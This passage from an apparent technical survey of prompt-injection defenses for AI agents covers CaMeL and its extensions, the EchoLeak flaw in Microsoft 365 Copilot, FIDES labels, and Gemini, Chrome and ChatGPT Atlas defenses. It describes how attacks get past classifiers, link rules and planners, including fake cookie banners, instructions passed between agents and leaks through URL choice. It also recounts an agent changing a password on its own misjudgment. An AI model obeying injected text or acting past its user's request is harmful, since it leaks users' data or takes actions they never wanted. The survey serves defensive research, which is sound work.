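Li and colleagues tested CaMeL with four models, and it completed no tasks with any of them. It stopped every attack, but an agent that did nothing would do the same. By contrast, the Qwen model trained with SecPO completed most of AgentDyn's tasks, although it is much newer than GPT-4o.

Because every AgentDyn task requires a change of plan, CaMeL was almost bound to do badly. The result doesn't show how often real users ask for such things. If CaMeL failed all six of the AgentDojo tasks that need a new plan, it completed about 82% of the rest. Its overall completion rate would then be roughly

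82% × (1 − q),

where q is the share of requests that need a new plan. At AgentDojo's q of 6%, this gives 77%. If half of all requests need a new plan, it gives 41%. CaMeL could therefore suit an assistant that handles routine payments and still be useless for debugging.

The people making this objection also produced much of the evidence for it. Chaowei Xiao co-wrote *AgentDyn*, *AutoDojo* and the position paper, and helped develop DRIFT. This is a reason for other groups to measure q, but the example of the retired address doesn't depend on any benchmark.

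### Planning for a screen nobody has seen

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) shows that a fixed plan can work for an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Such agents seem especially unsuited to one, because a window may already be open or a website may first show a cookie prompt. To make the plan work, the planner writes branches for situations it can foresee.

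At each step, the program has a quarantined model describe the screen. It then checks the description against a prediction, such as "a cookie banner is visible", and chooses a branch based on the result. The programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for CaMeL's AgentDojo programs. Roughly half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that a given run never used.

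Foerster and colleagues tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in a web browser, office software and other desktop programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed 109 automatically graded tasks without the defense. With it, the agent completed 31 of these (28%) in one attempt, and 62 (57%) when the planner wrote five separate plans and any success counted. The paper's headline uses the second figure, but that figure assumes that something can pick out the successful attempt. Trying five plans also doesn't suit a task like buying one plane ticket, because more than one attempt could result in a purchase.

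Branching plans are therefore more practical than the position paper suggests, but agents that use them still fail many tasks. An attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering also confirms the paper's warning about branches. In this attack, an advertisement imitates a cookie banner. The plan already includes a step for closing cookie banners, so the quarantined model finds the fake one and the agent clicks it, which opens the attacker's website. The attack does not violate control-flow integrity, because every action was in the original plan.

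A policy could hardly stop this. Software can check the recipient in a call to `send_email`, but `click(412, 280)` doesn't indicate what is at that point on the screen. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screenshot with the web page's underlying code and asking a second model to verify the click. The code check stopped the fake banner in some advertisements but not in others. The second model missed an attack that changed an advertisement's pixels to mislead the model reading the screen. The researchers conclude that any defense against such attacks on computer-use agents will have to be probabilistic.

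### Letting a model decide a little

*Architecting Secure AI Agents* accepts that an agent must sometimes change its plan because of what it reads. The system then has to tell legitimate changes from malicious ones, and fixed rules often can't. Code can check that a new web address is on an approved list, but it can't easily judge whether an unfamiliar address serves the user's purpose. The paper proposes letting a language model make such decisions, as long as the surrounding software tightly restricts what the model reads and can decide.

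In the billing example, the agent proposes replacing `/v1/invoices` with `/v2/invoices/search`. A separate judge model, used only to decide whether the change is justified, receives a structured record of the task and the proposed change, but not the error message or the new documentation. An attacker who controls the documentation can still influence the proposal, but can't send the judge paragraphs of persuasive text directly.

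Another proposal has the agent's model list the instructions it intends to follow. Ordinary code then looks for each one in the user's request and in the material the agent has read. If an instruction came from that material, the code can block it or ask the user. The paper predicts that training a model to report these instructions faithfully will be easier than training it to ignore all malicious ones.

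A model can also write a check before an untrusted page arrives. If the user wants a company's fourth-quarter revenue, the model might write code that accepts only a number from the matching cell of a table. An instruction elsewhere on the page then has no effect, but the code would still accept a false number in that cell.

None of these proposals comes with test results. A structured record can also contain words that an attacker chose, such as the name of a software package. In the paper's example, a bug report's steps for reproducing the bug include downloading and running a hostile program. A judge might approve the steps because they look relevant to the task. The paper says such cases may need human judgment or a company policy.

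*AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tests a related design. The main agent gives each tool call to a separate worker, which reads the result and returns only values in a required format. The main agent never sees the original text, but it can use the values to choose its next step, so it doesn't need a fixed plan.

This agent completed 64.4% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, slightly more than the 63.5% it completed without the defense. Attacks succeeded 2.19% of the time with the separate workers alone and 0.78% of the time with the full defense, which adds one check that reviews proposed tool calls and another that removes suspicious text.

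Wen and colleagues report that the design also withstood adaptive attacks, but it doesn't provide CaMeL's guarantee because the values that workers return can change which tools the main agent calls. A worker can return an instruction in a field for a written summary, but not in one that accepts only a number.

With designs like these, the question becomes what each part of the agent must get right, rather than which layer should carry the defense. In Bob's case, the interpreter must check every call, and someone must keep the list of permitted readers correct. The planner must write a sensible program, but the attacker's text never reaches it. The quarantined model can get Bob's address wrong, because checking the address against the list catches the mistake. If the user had asked for a summary of the meeting instead, no check would catch a false summary, so the model's training would matter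 a great deal.

The position paper's judge similarly has to be robust only when deciding whether a short record justifies a particular change. That is a smaller problem than resisting attacks in any email during any task, and developers could train and test a model specifically for it. However, the decision again has a failure rate, as the paper acknowledges. It aims to make simple attacks unlikely to succeed and to make sophisticated ones require substantial resources.

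### When one CaMeL agent instructs another

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent. In many newer systems, one agent divides a task among several others. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that the guarantee can fail in these systems even if every agent runs CaMeL.

A coordinating agent was asked to message Julie on Slack with a summary of all job applicants. It got the applicants' details from a database agent and passed a summary to a notification agent. The database contained an injected instruction to email the details to an outside address as well. The injection reached neither the coordinator's planner nor the database agent's planner, so both kept to their programs.

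But the coordinator inserted the summary into its instructions to the notification agent. That agent's planner treats whatever the coordinator sends as its user's request, so it treated the injected sentence as part of the request and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker. The agents had no policies in this test, but even a rule that recipients must come from the user might not have stopped the attack, because the attacker's address was now part of what the agent treated as the user's request.

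Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any system in which agents call one another as tools can lose control-flow integrity if at least one tool returns untrusted data. This happens when a user's request leads one agent to read such data and pass it to another as an instruction.

Multi-CaMeL gives each agent two channels to the agents it directs, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving planner sees only the instructions. The data keep their tags, so policies still apply to them.

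On a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, fixed attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, averaged over five models. The rate fell to 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and to zero with multi-CaMeL. But GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attack cases without any added defense, so these attacks are too weak to show how much CaMeL would improve its security. On AssetOpsBench, CaMeL lowered the task success rate, and multi-CaMeL lowered it further, by an average of 3.2 points across models and by less than one point for the two strongest.

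### From research code to products

These 2026 studies all tested CaMeL or its variants on benchmarks, and none mentions a mainstream product that uses the design. Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's developers, now works at AI Sequrity Company and co-authored both the computer-use and multi-agent extensions.

Adopting CaMeL takes more work than adding a filter or a proxy. Narisetty and colleagues point out that developers have to rewrite an existing agent to use it. Someone also has to write policies for each new set of tools. Willison hopes for a version with well-chosen default policies and a clear interface, so that users rarely have to think about the policies.

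Instead of fixing the plan in advance, Microsoft's FIDES, a related system, lets the planner choose one action at a time while hiding untrusted results from it. That flexibility can greatly increase token use. In the computer-use tests by Foerster and colleagues, the CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, while the FIDES version used 29.6 times as many because it sent the planner the full history at every step.

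## Microsoft 365 Copilot: the EchoLeak flaw and information-flow labels

Microsoft researchers published FIDES in May 2025, the same month the company finished fixing a serious flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot is an assistant that searches a company's email and documents to answer employees' questions. The flaw, which Aim Security discovered and named EchoLeak, let a stranger steal company data by sending an employee one email. The attack got past both a classifier and a fixed rule, so it can't be blamed entirely on either kind of defense.

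### What an attacker could have taken

Copilot could draw on an employee's emails, OneDrive and SharePoint files, and Teams conversations, according to United Nations University. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that an attacker could extract anything in Copilot's context, meaning everything it had gathered to answer a question. The employee only had to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the attacker's email, and didn't have to click on anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024.

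Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that both records describe a network attack that needs no privileges and no user action.

Aim Security told Microsoft about EchoLeak in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and both companies published the details on June 11 as CVE-2025-32711. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Microsoft's statement that no attacker had reached sensitive user data. Customers could hardly have checked this, because a successful attack gave the employee no visible sign that data had left.

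Willison (2025) considered EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks he had already seen in a dozen products. He calls what they have in common the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out.

### A missed email and a gap in a rule

Microsoft had a classifier that scanned incoming text for injections. It missed Aim Security's email, which read like an ordinary business request to a human recipient.

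Copilot couldn't send email by itself, so an attacker needed another way to get the stolen data out. Because a web link can carry data in its address, a fixed rule removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers, but it missed some ways of writing a link. A separate list of approved sites also failed, because a Microsoft service on the list could pass data on to other sites.

Let B be the set of answers that a rule blocks, and D the set of answers that would send data to an outsider. The rule guarantees that nothing in B gets through, but Copilot's users needed

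D ⊆ B,

which means that the rule blocks every dangerous answer. Software can enforce a rule perfectly and still let data out if D contains an answer that B doesn't. The approved `ping` command in Claude Code and the approved web address in Claude Cowork were gaps of this kind too.

A gap in a fixed rule can be worse than a classifier's occasional miss, because an attack that fits the gap works every time, against every customer, until someone fixes the rule. But developers can look for gaps systematically by listing all the ways an answer can make a browser contact another site, which is a long list but much shorter than a list of all persuasive emails.

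Having several layers of defense also helped less than it might seem, because Aim Security's researchers could study each layer until they had one attack that got past them all.

Either a more robust model or a stricter architecture could have stopped EchoLeak. A model that ignored the email would not have leaked the data, whatever the link rule missed, and a rule that kept strangers' emails away from internal documents would also have prevented the leak. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft's patches reportedly included an option to stop Copilot from using outside emails in certain contexts. They note that this makes Copilot less useful because it may overlook relevant information.

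### How Microsoft divides its defenses

*How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, July 2025) divides the company's defenses into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. Microsoft prefers deterministic defenses for their "hard guarantees" but says they aren't always possible; for example, nobody knows how to detect injections deterministically.

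Microsoft therefore uses probabilistic defenses to keep most injections from working. These include the system prompt, Spotlighting's markers around untrusted text, and a classifier called Prompt Shields. Microsoft expects some injections to get past all of them and relies on other measures to prevent harm. Companies can restrict which files Copilot may use, and Microsoft's software blocks known ways of sending data out. Where neither is enough, the user has to approve the action. In Outlook, for instance, Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to send it.

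Before EchoLeak became public, Johann Rehberger had reported that attackers could leak data through images in an answer, and Microsoft responded with a deterministic block. Microsoft says it also looks for variants whenever someone reports a flaw, but EchoLeak shows how hard it is to find them all.

Microsoft compares its approach to stack canaries and address randomization, which keep memory bugs from becoming working attacks. The comparison supports limiting damage, but it doesn't support the preference for guarantees, because both of those defenses are probabilistic.

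Microsoft also counts an injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, such as leaked data or an unintended action. Some injections only influence what the model writes, which Microsoft says is often not a security problem. But an employee who relies on a falsified contract summary could suffer a serious loss.

### A comparable flaw in 2026

In June 2026, Varonis researchers disclosed SearchLeak, a chain of three bugs in Copilot's enterprise search. The Next Web reports that an attacker could have stolen emails, calendar entries and files, but only if an employee clicked a link. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) lists severity scores of 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the National Vulnerability Database, although Microsoft also labeled the flaw critical. Microsoft has since mitigated it.

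The link led to a real microsoft.com address, so ordinary link filters were unlikely to flag it. EchoLeak had also used an approved Microsoft service. A rule that approves a whole domain cannot block attacks that misuse that domain's services.

Microsoft continues to add defenses of both kinds. Since July 2026, its email security product has quarantined messages that it confidently identifies as injections, according to a company notice (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft also advises developers to expect some attacks to succeed and to combine probabilistic and deterministic defenses, because it considers no single solution sufficient.

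### Labels that follow the data

A rule about links works only if its developers think of every kind of link. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which instead attaches restrictions to the data by giving each piece two labels. The integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label lists who may read it, which for an email could be its sender and recipients.

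If a program combines two pieces of data, x and y, the result is trusted only if both x and y are trusted. Only people who may read both may read the result:

readers(x and y together) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

Combining data can therefore add restrictions but never remove them. The integrity label follows Biba's idea that information can't become more trustworthy as it moves through a system.

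FIDES gives everything the model writes the combined label of the whole conversation, because anything the model has read could have influenced its output and FIDES doesn't try to work out which words did. After the model reads one stranger's email, FIDES labels everything the model writes as untrusted.

Ordinary code checks the labels before each tool call. Under one policy, the agent may take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if the call is trusted. Under another, it may send a message only if

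recipients ⊆ readers(message),

so that everyone who receives the message may read what it contains. Developers can apply either policy to a tool or combine them.

### Passing on text without reading it

With these checks alone, an agent could do very little after reading its first email. FIDES avoids this by hiding some data from the model. If a tool returns data that would add restrictions to the conversation, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can use that name in later tool calls without seeing the data.

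Suppose Ana asks her agent to summarize her two latest emails and send the summary to her manager, Omar. One email is from her colleague Lee, who also sent it to Omar. The other is from a stranger and contains an instruction to forward the salary document to an outside address. In simplified notation, the agent makes three calls:

```
#emails  = read_emails(2)
#summary = ask_isolated_model("Summarize these emails", #emails)
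send_message(to="Omar", text=#summary)
```

The agent's main model receives the names `#emails` and `#summary` but not the text they stand for. An isolated model, which has no tools, reads the emails and writes the summary. Because the main model has read nothing untrusted, FIDES treats its decision to message Omar as trusted. FIDES inserts the summary only when it carries out the last call.

The summary is untrusted. Ana, Lee and Omar may read the first email, while only Ana and the stranger may read the second. The summary's combined label therefore permits only Ana to read it, so sending it to Omar fails the confidentiality check. A strict policy would block the message, but Costa and colleagues used a more permissive one in their tests, which allows it if the call itself is trusted. Ana asked for the summary to go to Omar, so FIDES treats the disclosure as intentional.

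The injected instruction reaches only the isolated model, which can't forward anything. If the main model opened `#emails` and obeyed the instruction, its call to forward the salary document would fail both checks, because the call would be untrusted and the outside address wouldn't be among the document's permitted readers. The stranger could still make the isolated model write a false or empty summary.

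Unlike CaMeL's planner, the main model can read trusted results before it chooses its next call.

### Letting untrusted text answer one question

Sometimes the agent's next step depends on the contents of an email. For example, Ana might ask it to schedule a meeting if someone has requested one. FIDES can have the isolated model check for a request, restrict its answer to yes or no, and reveal only that answer to the main model. A policy can then permit the agent to create a calendar entry using details that the isolated model extracts into another hidden variable.

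An answer chosen from k options carries at most log₂ k bits of information, so a yes or no carries at most one bit. A stranger can't fit an instruction to forward a salary document into one bit, but one bit is enough to make the agent schedule an unwanted meeting. The limit applies to each answer separately, so if an agent asks 20 yes-or-no questions about the same email, the stranger can choose among up to 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations of answers.

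Costa and colleagues left these restricted answers out of their AgentDojo tests because most of its tasks don't need them, so the tests don't measure how well the restricted answers work.

### Results on AgentDojo

With GPT-4o and no defense, 152 attacks succeeded. FIDES reduced this to 21 with its policy checks off. With the checks on, AgentDojo counted three successes, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and judged that none was a real injection. They found that AgentDojo sometimes counts an attack as successful even if the policy blocked the call.

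The next table gives the share of ordinary tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it. The "checks only" agent enforces the same policies as FIDES but has no hidden variables.

| Application | GPT-4o, no defense | GPT-4o, checks only | GPT-4o, FIDES | o1, no defense | o1, checks only | o1, FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
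| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 84.0% | 44.4% | 60.8% |

Someone deciding whether to adopt FIDES would compare it, with its checks on, to an undefended agent. By that measure, its task completion rate was 34 percentage points lower with GPT-4o and 23 points lower with o1, a much larger drop than the seven points CaMeL lost on AgentDojo with o3. Costa and colleagues call the loss of usefulness modest. They emphasize that FIDES with o1 completes 16 points more tasks than the agent with checks only, and that it falls 6.3 points short of the undefended agent when both run without checks.

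Many of the failures were by design. Several banking tasks ask the agent to follow the instructions in a file, which the policies are supposed to prevent. About 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks require the agent to choose its actions based on what it reads, compared with 5% of the office tasks. Other failures were GPT-4o's mistakes, such as confusing the names of hidden variables. The stronger o1 model used these variables better, especially in the travel tasks.

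An agent can also follow every policy and still act foolishly. One user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the descriptions, so the agent judged the transactions by their amounts and dates, decided that a large payment was suspicious, and changed the password. This violated no policy, because the agent had read only data labeled as trusted.

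### What the labels and policies miss

Costa and colleagues recorded zero successful attacks partly because of how they assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but a real developer doesn't know in advance where attackers will put their text. An adaptive attacker would look for a field wrongly labeled as trusted.

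The policies also ignored the labels of a payment's amount and account number, although they checked whether the main model's call was trusted. As with Progent, an attacker who changed the account number on a bill could therefore redirect the payment. FIDES can enforce a stricter policy that also checks the account number's label, but then the agent couldn't pay a new supplier's bill without Ana's approval.

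EchoLeak suggests another gap, since Costa and colleagues treat an answer to the user as harmless and don't check it against a policy. In EchoLeak, the data left through Copilot's answer. A developer using FIDES for an assistant like Copilot would have to treat displaying an answer as a possible way to send data out, and the design allows this.

FIDES tracks data that moves directly from one place to another, but not what an attacker can infer from the agent's choice of actions. Costa and colleagues decided against a stronger guarantee because it would essentially stop an agent from doing anything an outsider can observe once the agent has used a tool that may read secret data. They also don't try to stop injections that only change what the agent tells its user, but the false text keeps its untrusted label, so an interface could warn the user.

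### From research to a product

In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. The announcement, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), claims that most agents rely on a defensive system prompt or a homemade list of permitted actions, and that "Neither is deterministic." That is true of the system prompt, but a list enforced by ordinary code is deterministic by Microsoft's own 2025 definition. The usual weakness of such a list is that it doesn't cover everything it should. Labels don't remove that weakness, because someone still has to assign them and write the policies.

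Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes two policies for real agents, that untrusted data may never influence a consequential action and that data may go only where its confidentiality label permits. Microsoft expects the software to ask the user for approval only when it matters, and to show where untrusted data came from or who would gain access to private data. These requests might make people more careful than routine ones do, but Microsoft's claim needs testing with real users.

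The same post applies labels to an attack on coding assistants. A stranger opens an issue in a public code repository and asks the assistant to post information from a private one as a comment. Under the confidentiality policy, an agent that has read the private repository can't post its contents publicly, however the stranger words the request. Microsoft has built prototypes with its coding agent, GitHub Copilot CLI.

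This protection works only if the private repository is labeled correctly. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed version of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults would require treating unlabeled data as untrusted.

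## Gemini: adversarial training combined with fixed rules

Google protects Gemini, its family of language models, with a mix of probabilistic and deterministic defenses similar to Microsoft's. Because Google also develops Gemini, it can train the models themselves to resist injections.

### Training Gemini 2.5 on attacks

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini as an assistant with access to a user's email and calendar. The attacker controlled one item that Gemini retrieved, such as an email, and tried to make Gemini send the user's private information to an outside address.

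Four automated attacks generated the injections. In one, a language model revised each injection based on how close the previous one came to working. Another started with a blunt request and added random text, keeping whatever raised the chance of success. A third was TAP, the branching search that Chen and colleagues later used against SecPO.

Google then trained Gemini on automatically generated injections, much as SecPO's developers later did with open models. Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the training hardly reduced performance on normal tasks. On a fixed set of attacks, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%, but the strongest attacks recovered much of their earlier success rate once adapted to the trained model. In one test with a warning about injections added to the prompt, the success rate was 6.2%. The researchers concluded that Gemini needed several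 layers of defense.

Gemini 2.5 did badly in later tests, including those in *The Attacker Moves Second*. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate was highest against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%, and lowest against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%. Several of the researchers work for Google's competitors, but contestants saw the models under random names, so they couldn't single out Gemini.

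Shi, Lin and colleagues warned that a more capable model isn't automatically safer. A model that follows instructions better may also follow an attacker's instructions better. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between capability and robustness, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was both highly capable and highly vulnerable.

Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was also vulnerable to indirect attacks, which succeeded 60.0% of the time on *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), the benchmark that Chen and colleagues used for SecPO. The attacks succeeded only 35.9% of the time against GPT-5.4, even though an automated attacker had developed them against another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1.

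### Current Gemini models

Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, is much harder to attack. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report that attacks saved from Gray Swan's competitions succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. These Google DeepMind researchers suspected that such low rates made the problem look solved, so they built a stronger attacker.

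The attacker is a group of 16 agents in eight teams. Each agent writes injections, tries up to 20 of them on the target and sees how close each one came to succeeding. The agents share notes and a ranking of the best attempts, and most teams begin with a strategy that worked on an older Gemini model.

In one of the 100 test scenarios, a user asks Gemini to book a tutoring session. The booking tool's reply contains an injection meant to make Gemini enter a particular blood pressure and heart rate in a health app. The attack succeeds only if Gemini calls the right tool with almost exactly the right values.

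The table shows the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeded. The attacking agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, and Google had switched off all defenses outside the Gemini models.

| Target | Within 150 queries | Within 320 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 (open model) | 95% | 99% |

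Most of the attacker's goals were harmless. Kurakin and colleagues chose them to measure whether a model obeys injected instructions, since a model might obey many injections and still refuse an obviously harmful one. The table therefore probably overstates how often an attacker could steal data or money. However, harmless steps can combine into a harmful result, as when a ransomware attack lists files, encrypts them and deletes the originals.

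Argon's resistance depended heavily on the attacker. When weaker Gemini models ran the attacking agents, their attacks on Argon succeeded in at most about one in 100 scenarios within 150 queries. The greater capability that made Argon a better defender also made it the best attacker in the test. An attack success rate near zero can therefore become outdated when a better model is released, even if the defended model stays the same.

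The attacker's success rate also shows no sign of the flattening seen with Claude Opus 4.5. At the pace of the first 150 queries, the attacker would have broken about 26% of Argon's scenarios within 320 queries, but it broke 34%. With only 100 scenarios, chance could explain some of the difference. Another likely reason is that the agents learned from one another's attempts.

An attacker that learns from its successes might do better still. In the main test, the attacker used a fixed list of strategies. In a separate test against Gemini 3.8 Flash, it started with an empty list and added a strategy whenever an attack succeeded. Its success rate within 150 queries was 95%, compared with 66% in the main test. Kurakin and colleagues don't report this test for Argon.

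### Google's argument for a hybrid

Google had argued for combining rules with model judgment long before these results. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) write in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* that traditional restrictions lack the context that versatile agents need and can make those agents much less useful. But models can still be manipulated, so their judgment alone can't provide a strong enough guarantee.

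In one of Google's examples, software outside the model blocks every purchase above $500 and asks the user about purchases between $100 and $500. This limits each purchase to $500, whatever the model has read. An attacker could still make the agent buy 50 items at $99 each, unless the rule also counts earlier purchases, which Google's design allows.

Other decisions are harder to turn into rules. An agent that reads a document and then sends an email may be sharing a summary, as the user asked, or leaking the document to an attacker. Díaz and colleagues argue that a simple rule can't easily distinguish these cases, but a model can take the user's request into account. They want fixed rules to prevent the worst outcomes and models for the finer judgments.

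This is a good argument against relying on simple rules, but it is weaker against systems such as FIDES and CaMeL, which can check whether the recipient may read the document. Google's products borrow from CaMeL but don't adopt its full design. Díaz and Olive (2025) call the hybrid an "aspirational framework", so their argument doesn't establish how well any particular product works.

### The layers in Gemini

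Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* (November 2026) illustrates the current layers of defense with the example of a user who asks why last month's electric bill was $389. Gemini opens the utility's website, reads old bills in the user's email and runs scripts to compare hourly usage. One email might be a fake promotion with hidden instructions to send details from the inbox to an outside link.

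The last column of the table gives the harm that each layer could stop if every other layer failed.

| Layer | Type | Harm it could stop alone |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated virtual machines for browsing and running code | Deterministic | Hostile code reaching the user's own computer |
| Classifiers that scan emails, files and web pages | Probabilistic | Any harm from an injection they recognize |
| The model's own checks for injections | Probabilistic | Any harm from an injection the model ignores |
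| Rules for outbound links | Deterministic | Private data leaving through a forbidden web address |
| Policy Guardian, which checks commands and file edits | Both | Deleted files or access to sensitive system files |
| Action Safety Agent, which reviews actions on websites and in apps | Probabilistic | Purchases or messages the user didn't want |
| User takeover at sign-in pages | Deterministic | Theft of a password that the model never receives |

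Policy Guardian uses fixed rules to approve routine commands quickly. A language model judges ambiguous or risky commands against the user's request and the session so far. Google says Policy Guardian blocks destructive commands but doesn't say whether a rule or the model decides this, so it is unclear how much of this protection is guaranteed. A mistake in the rules could also let a dangerous command through without the model's review.

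The Action Safety Agent compares each proposed action with the user's request and the steps taken so far. It is meant to ask for confirmation before any high-impact action, even if the user has told Gemini to always allow a tool. This helps users who have granted permissions too freely, but a model still has to recognize which actions are high-impact.

Google describes no fixed rule about who may receive an email. If Gemini obeyed an injection to email the old bills to a stranger, the link rules apparently wouldn't apply. The isolated machine wouldn't help either, because Gemini would be using the user's connected mail account. Only the Action Safety Agent and the user could still stop the email.

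The fixed rules also wouldn't stop an injected web page from making Gemini blame the user's heat pump for an overcharge by the utility.

### The layers in Chrome

Chrome's agent works in the user's own browser, where the user may already be logged in to a bank or an employer's website. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, December 2025) describes the agent's defenses.

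| Layer | Type | Harm it could stop alone |
|---|---|---|
| Training, with Spotlighting for web content | Probabilistic | Any harm from an injection the model ignores |
| Classifier that checks every page | Probabilistic | Any harm from an injection it recognizes |
| User Alignment Critic, a model that reviews each action | Probabilistic | Actions that don't serve the user's request |
| Origin sets, which limit the sites the agent may use | Both | Actions on unrelated sites where the user is logged in |
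| Check on web addresses the model writes | Deterministic | Private data hidden in an invented address |
| Confirmation before opening sites on a sensitive list | Deterministic | Visits to a bank or medical site that the user would refuse |
| Stored passwords kept from the model | Deterministic | Theft of those passwords |
| Confirmation before purchases and messages | Probabilistic | Purchases and messages the user would refuse |

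The critic resembles the judge proposed in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*. It sees a description of the proposed action but none of the unfiltered web content, so text on a malicious page can't reach it directly. If the user wants a T-shirt and the agent tries to open a webmail account, the critic should veto the action. A harmful action that looks relevant is harder to catch. For example, the critic might approve buying the T-shirt from a fraudulent shop because the purchase matches the user's request.

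Much like Progent, origin sets combine model judgment with fixed enforcement. An origin is roughly a website's address. A variant of the critic decides whether each new origin is relevant to the task, and Chrome enforces the decision. If the critic hasn't approved the user's bank, an injection can't make the agent transfer money there. However, Chrome will also let the agent use a site that the critic approved by mistake.

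Parker's full design separates sites the agent may only read from sites where it may also click and type. An agent could then read reviews on one site and buy from another without being able to post private data on the review site. Google left this distinction out of the first version to keep it simple, because it didn't yet know how often the limits would interfere with users' tasks.

The check on web addresses allows only known, public ones. This stops an agent from putting a user's phone number into a new address on an attacker's site, but the agent's choice among allowed addresses can still leak information. If an attacker had 1,024 pages that passed the check, the agent's choice of one would reveal up to ten bits. Four visits could reveal a ten-digit phone number, which takes about 33 bits. The critic would first have to approve the attacker's site, and leaking a long document this way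 would take many visits.

*Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) described largely the same design for companies and added that an employee's agent can't access data the employee isn't allowed to see. This limits the damage from an injection, but an injection could still make the agent misuse data the employee can see, such as the salary document in a manager's files.

### Evidence for the combination

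Independent tests cover Gemini models much better than they cover the layers around them. Google's posts on the complete systems in Gemini and Chrome describe the design and the company's own testing but give no attack success rates. Parker says Chrome's developers continuously measure the rate to see whether a change has weakened the defenses, so Google has figures it could publish.

Kurakin and colleagues ran one small test with outside defenses switched on. They attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash through Vertex AI, Google's service for developers, in 80 AgentDojo scenarios. A version of their attacker using the open model GLM-5.3 succeeded in six scenarios within 25 queries, and an older public attack succeeded in two.

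These rates are low for a model that failed almost every scenario in the main test, but the two tests used different tasks and attackers. Kurakin and colleagues didn't repeat the AgentDojo test with the defenses off, so their results don't show how many attacks the defenses stopped. Vertex AI's protections may also differ from those in the Gemini app or Chrome.

The layers may share some weaknesses too, since Google built Chrome's critic with Gemini. Keeping web content away from the critic should help, but Google hasn't published how often the critic and the main model make the same mistake.

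Outside researchers have found ways through Google's defenses. Tenable's *The Trifecta* describes three flaws in Gemini products, all since fixed. One let an attacker use Gemini's browsing tool to extract a user's saved information and location. Google pays researchers up to $20,000 for reporting serious breaches of the Chrome agent's security boundaries. But a list of fixed flaws omits failed attempts, so it can't be used to calculate how often attacks succeed.

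Gray Swan is holding a three-week public contest that could provide better evidence, because people attack finished products with all their defenses in place. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from Reflection, an AI developer taking part with its Beam model, calls the contest the largest and most realistic test of its kind. The report's description of the contest doesn't mention Gemini.

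## ChatGPT: automated attack training and Lockdown Mode

ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, has an agent mode that reads pages, clicks and types in the user's own browser, so it faces much the same risks as Chrome's agent. OpenAI has responded mainly by building automated attackers and training its models to resist them. It also offers a setting that turns off the riskiest features for users who need stronger protection.

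### An attacker for Atlas

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker, a language model that the company trained with reinforcement learning to write injections. The attacker sends a draft injection to a simulator, which runs the Atlas agent as if the agent had come across that text. The simulator returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the draft and tries again, often several times.

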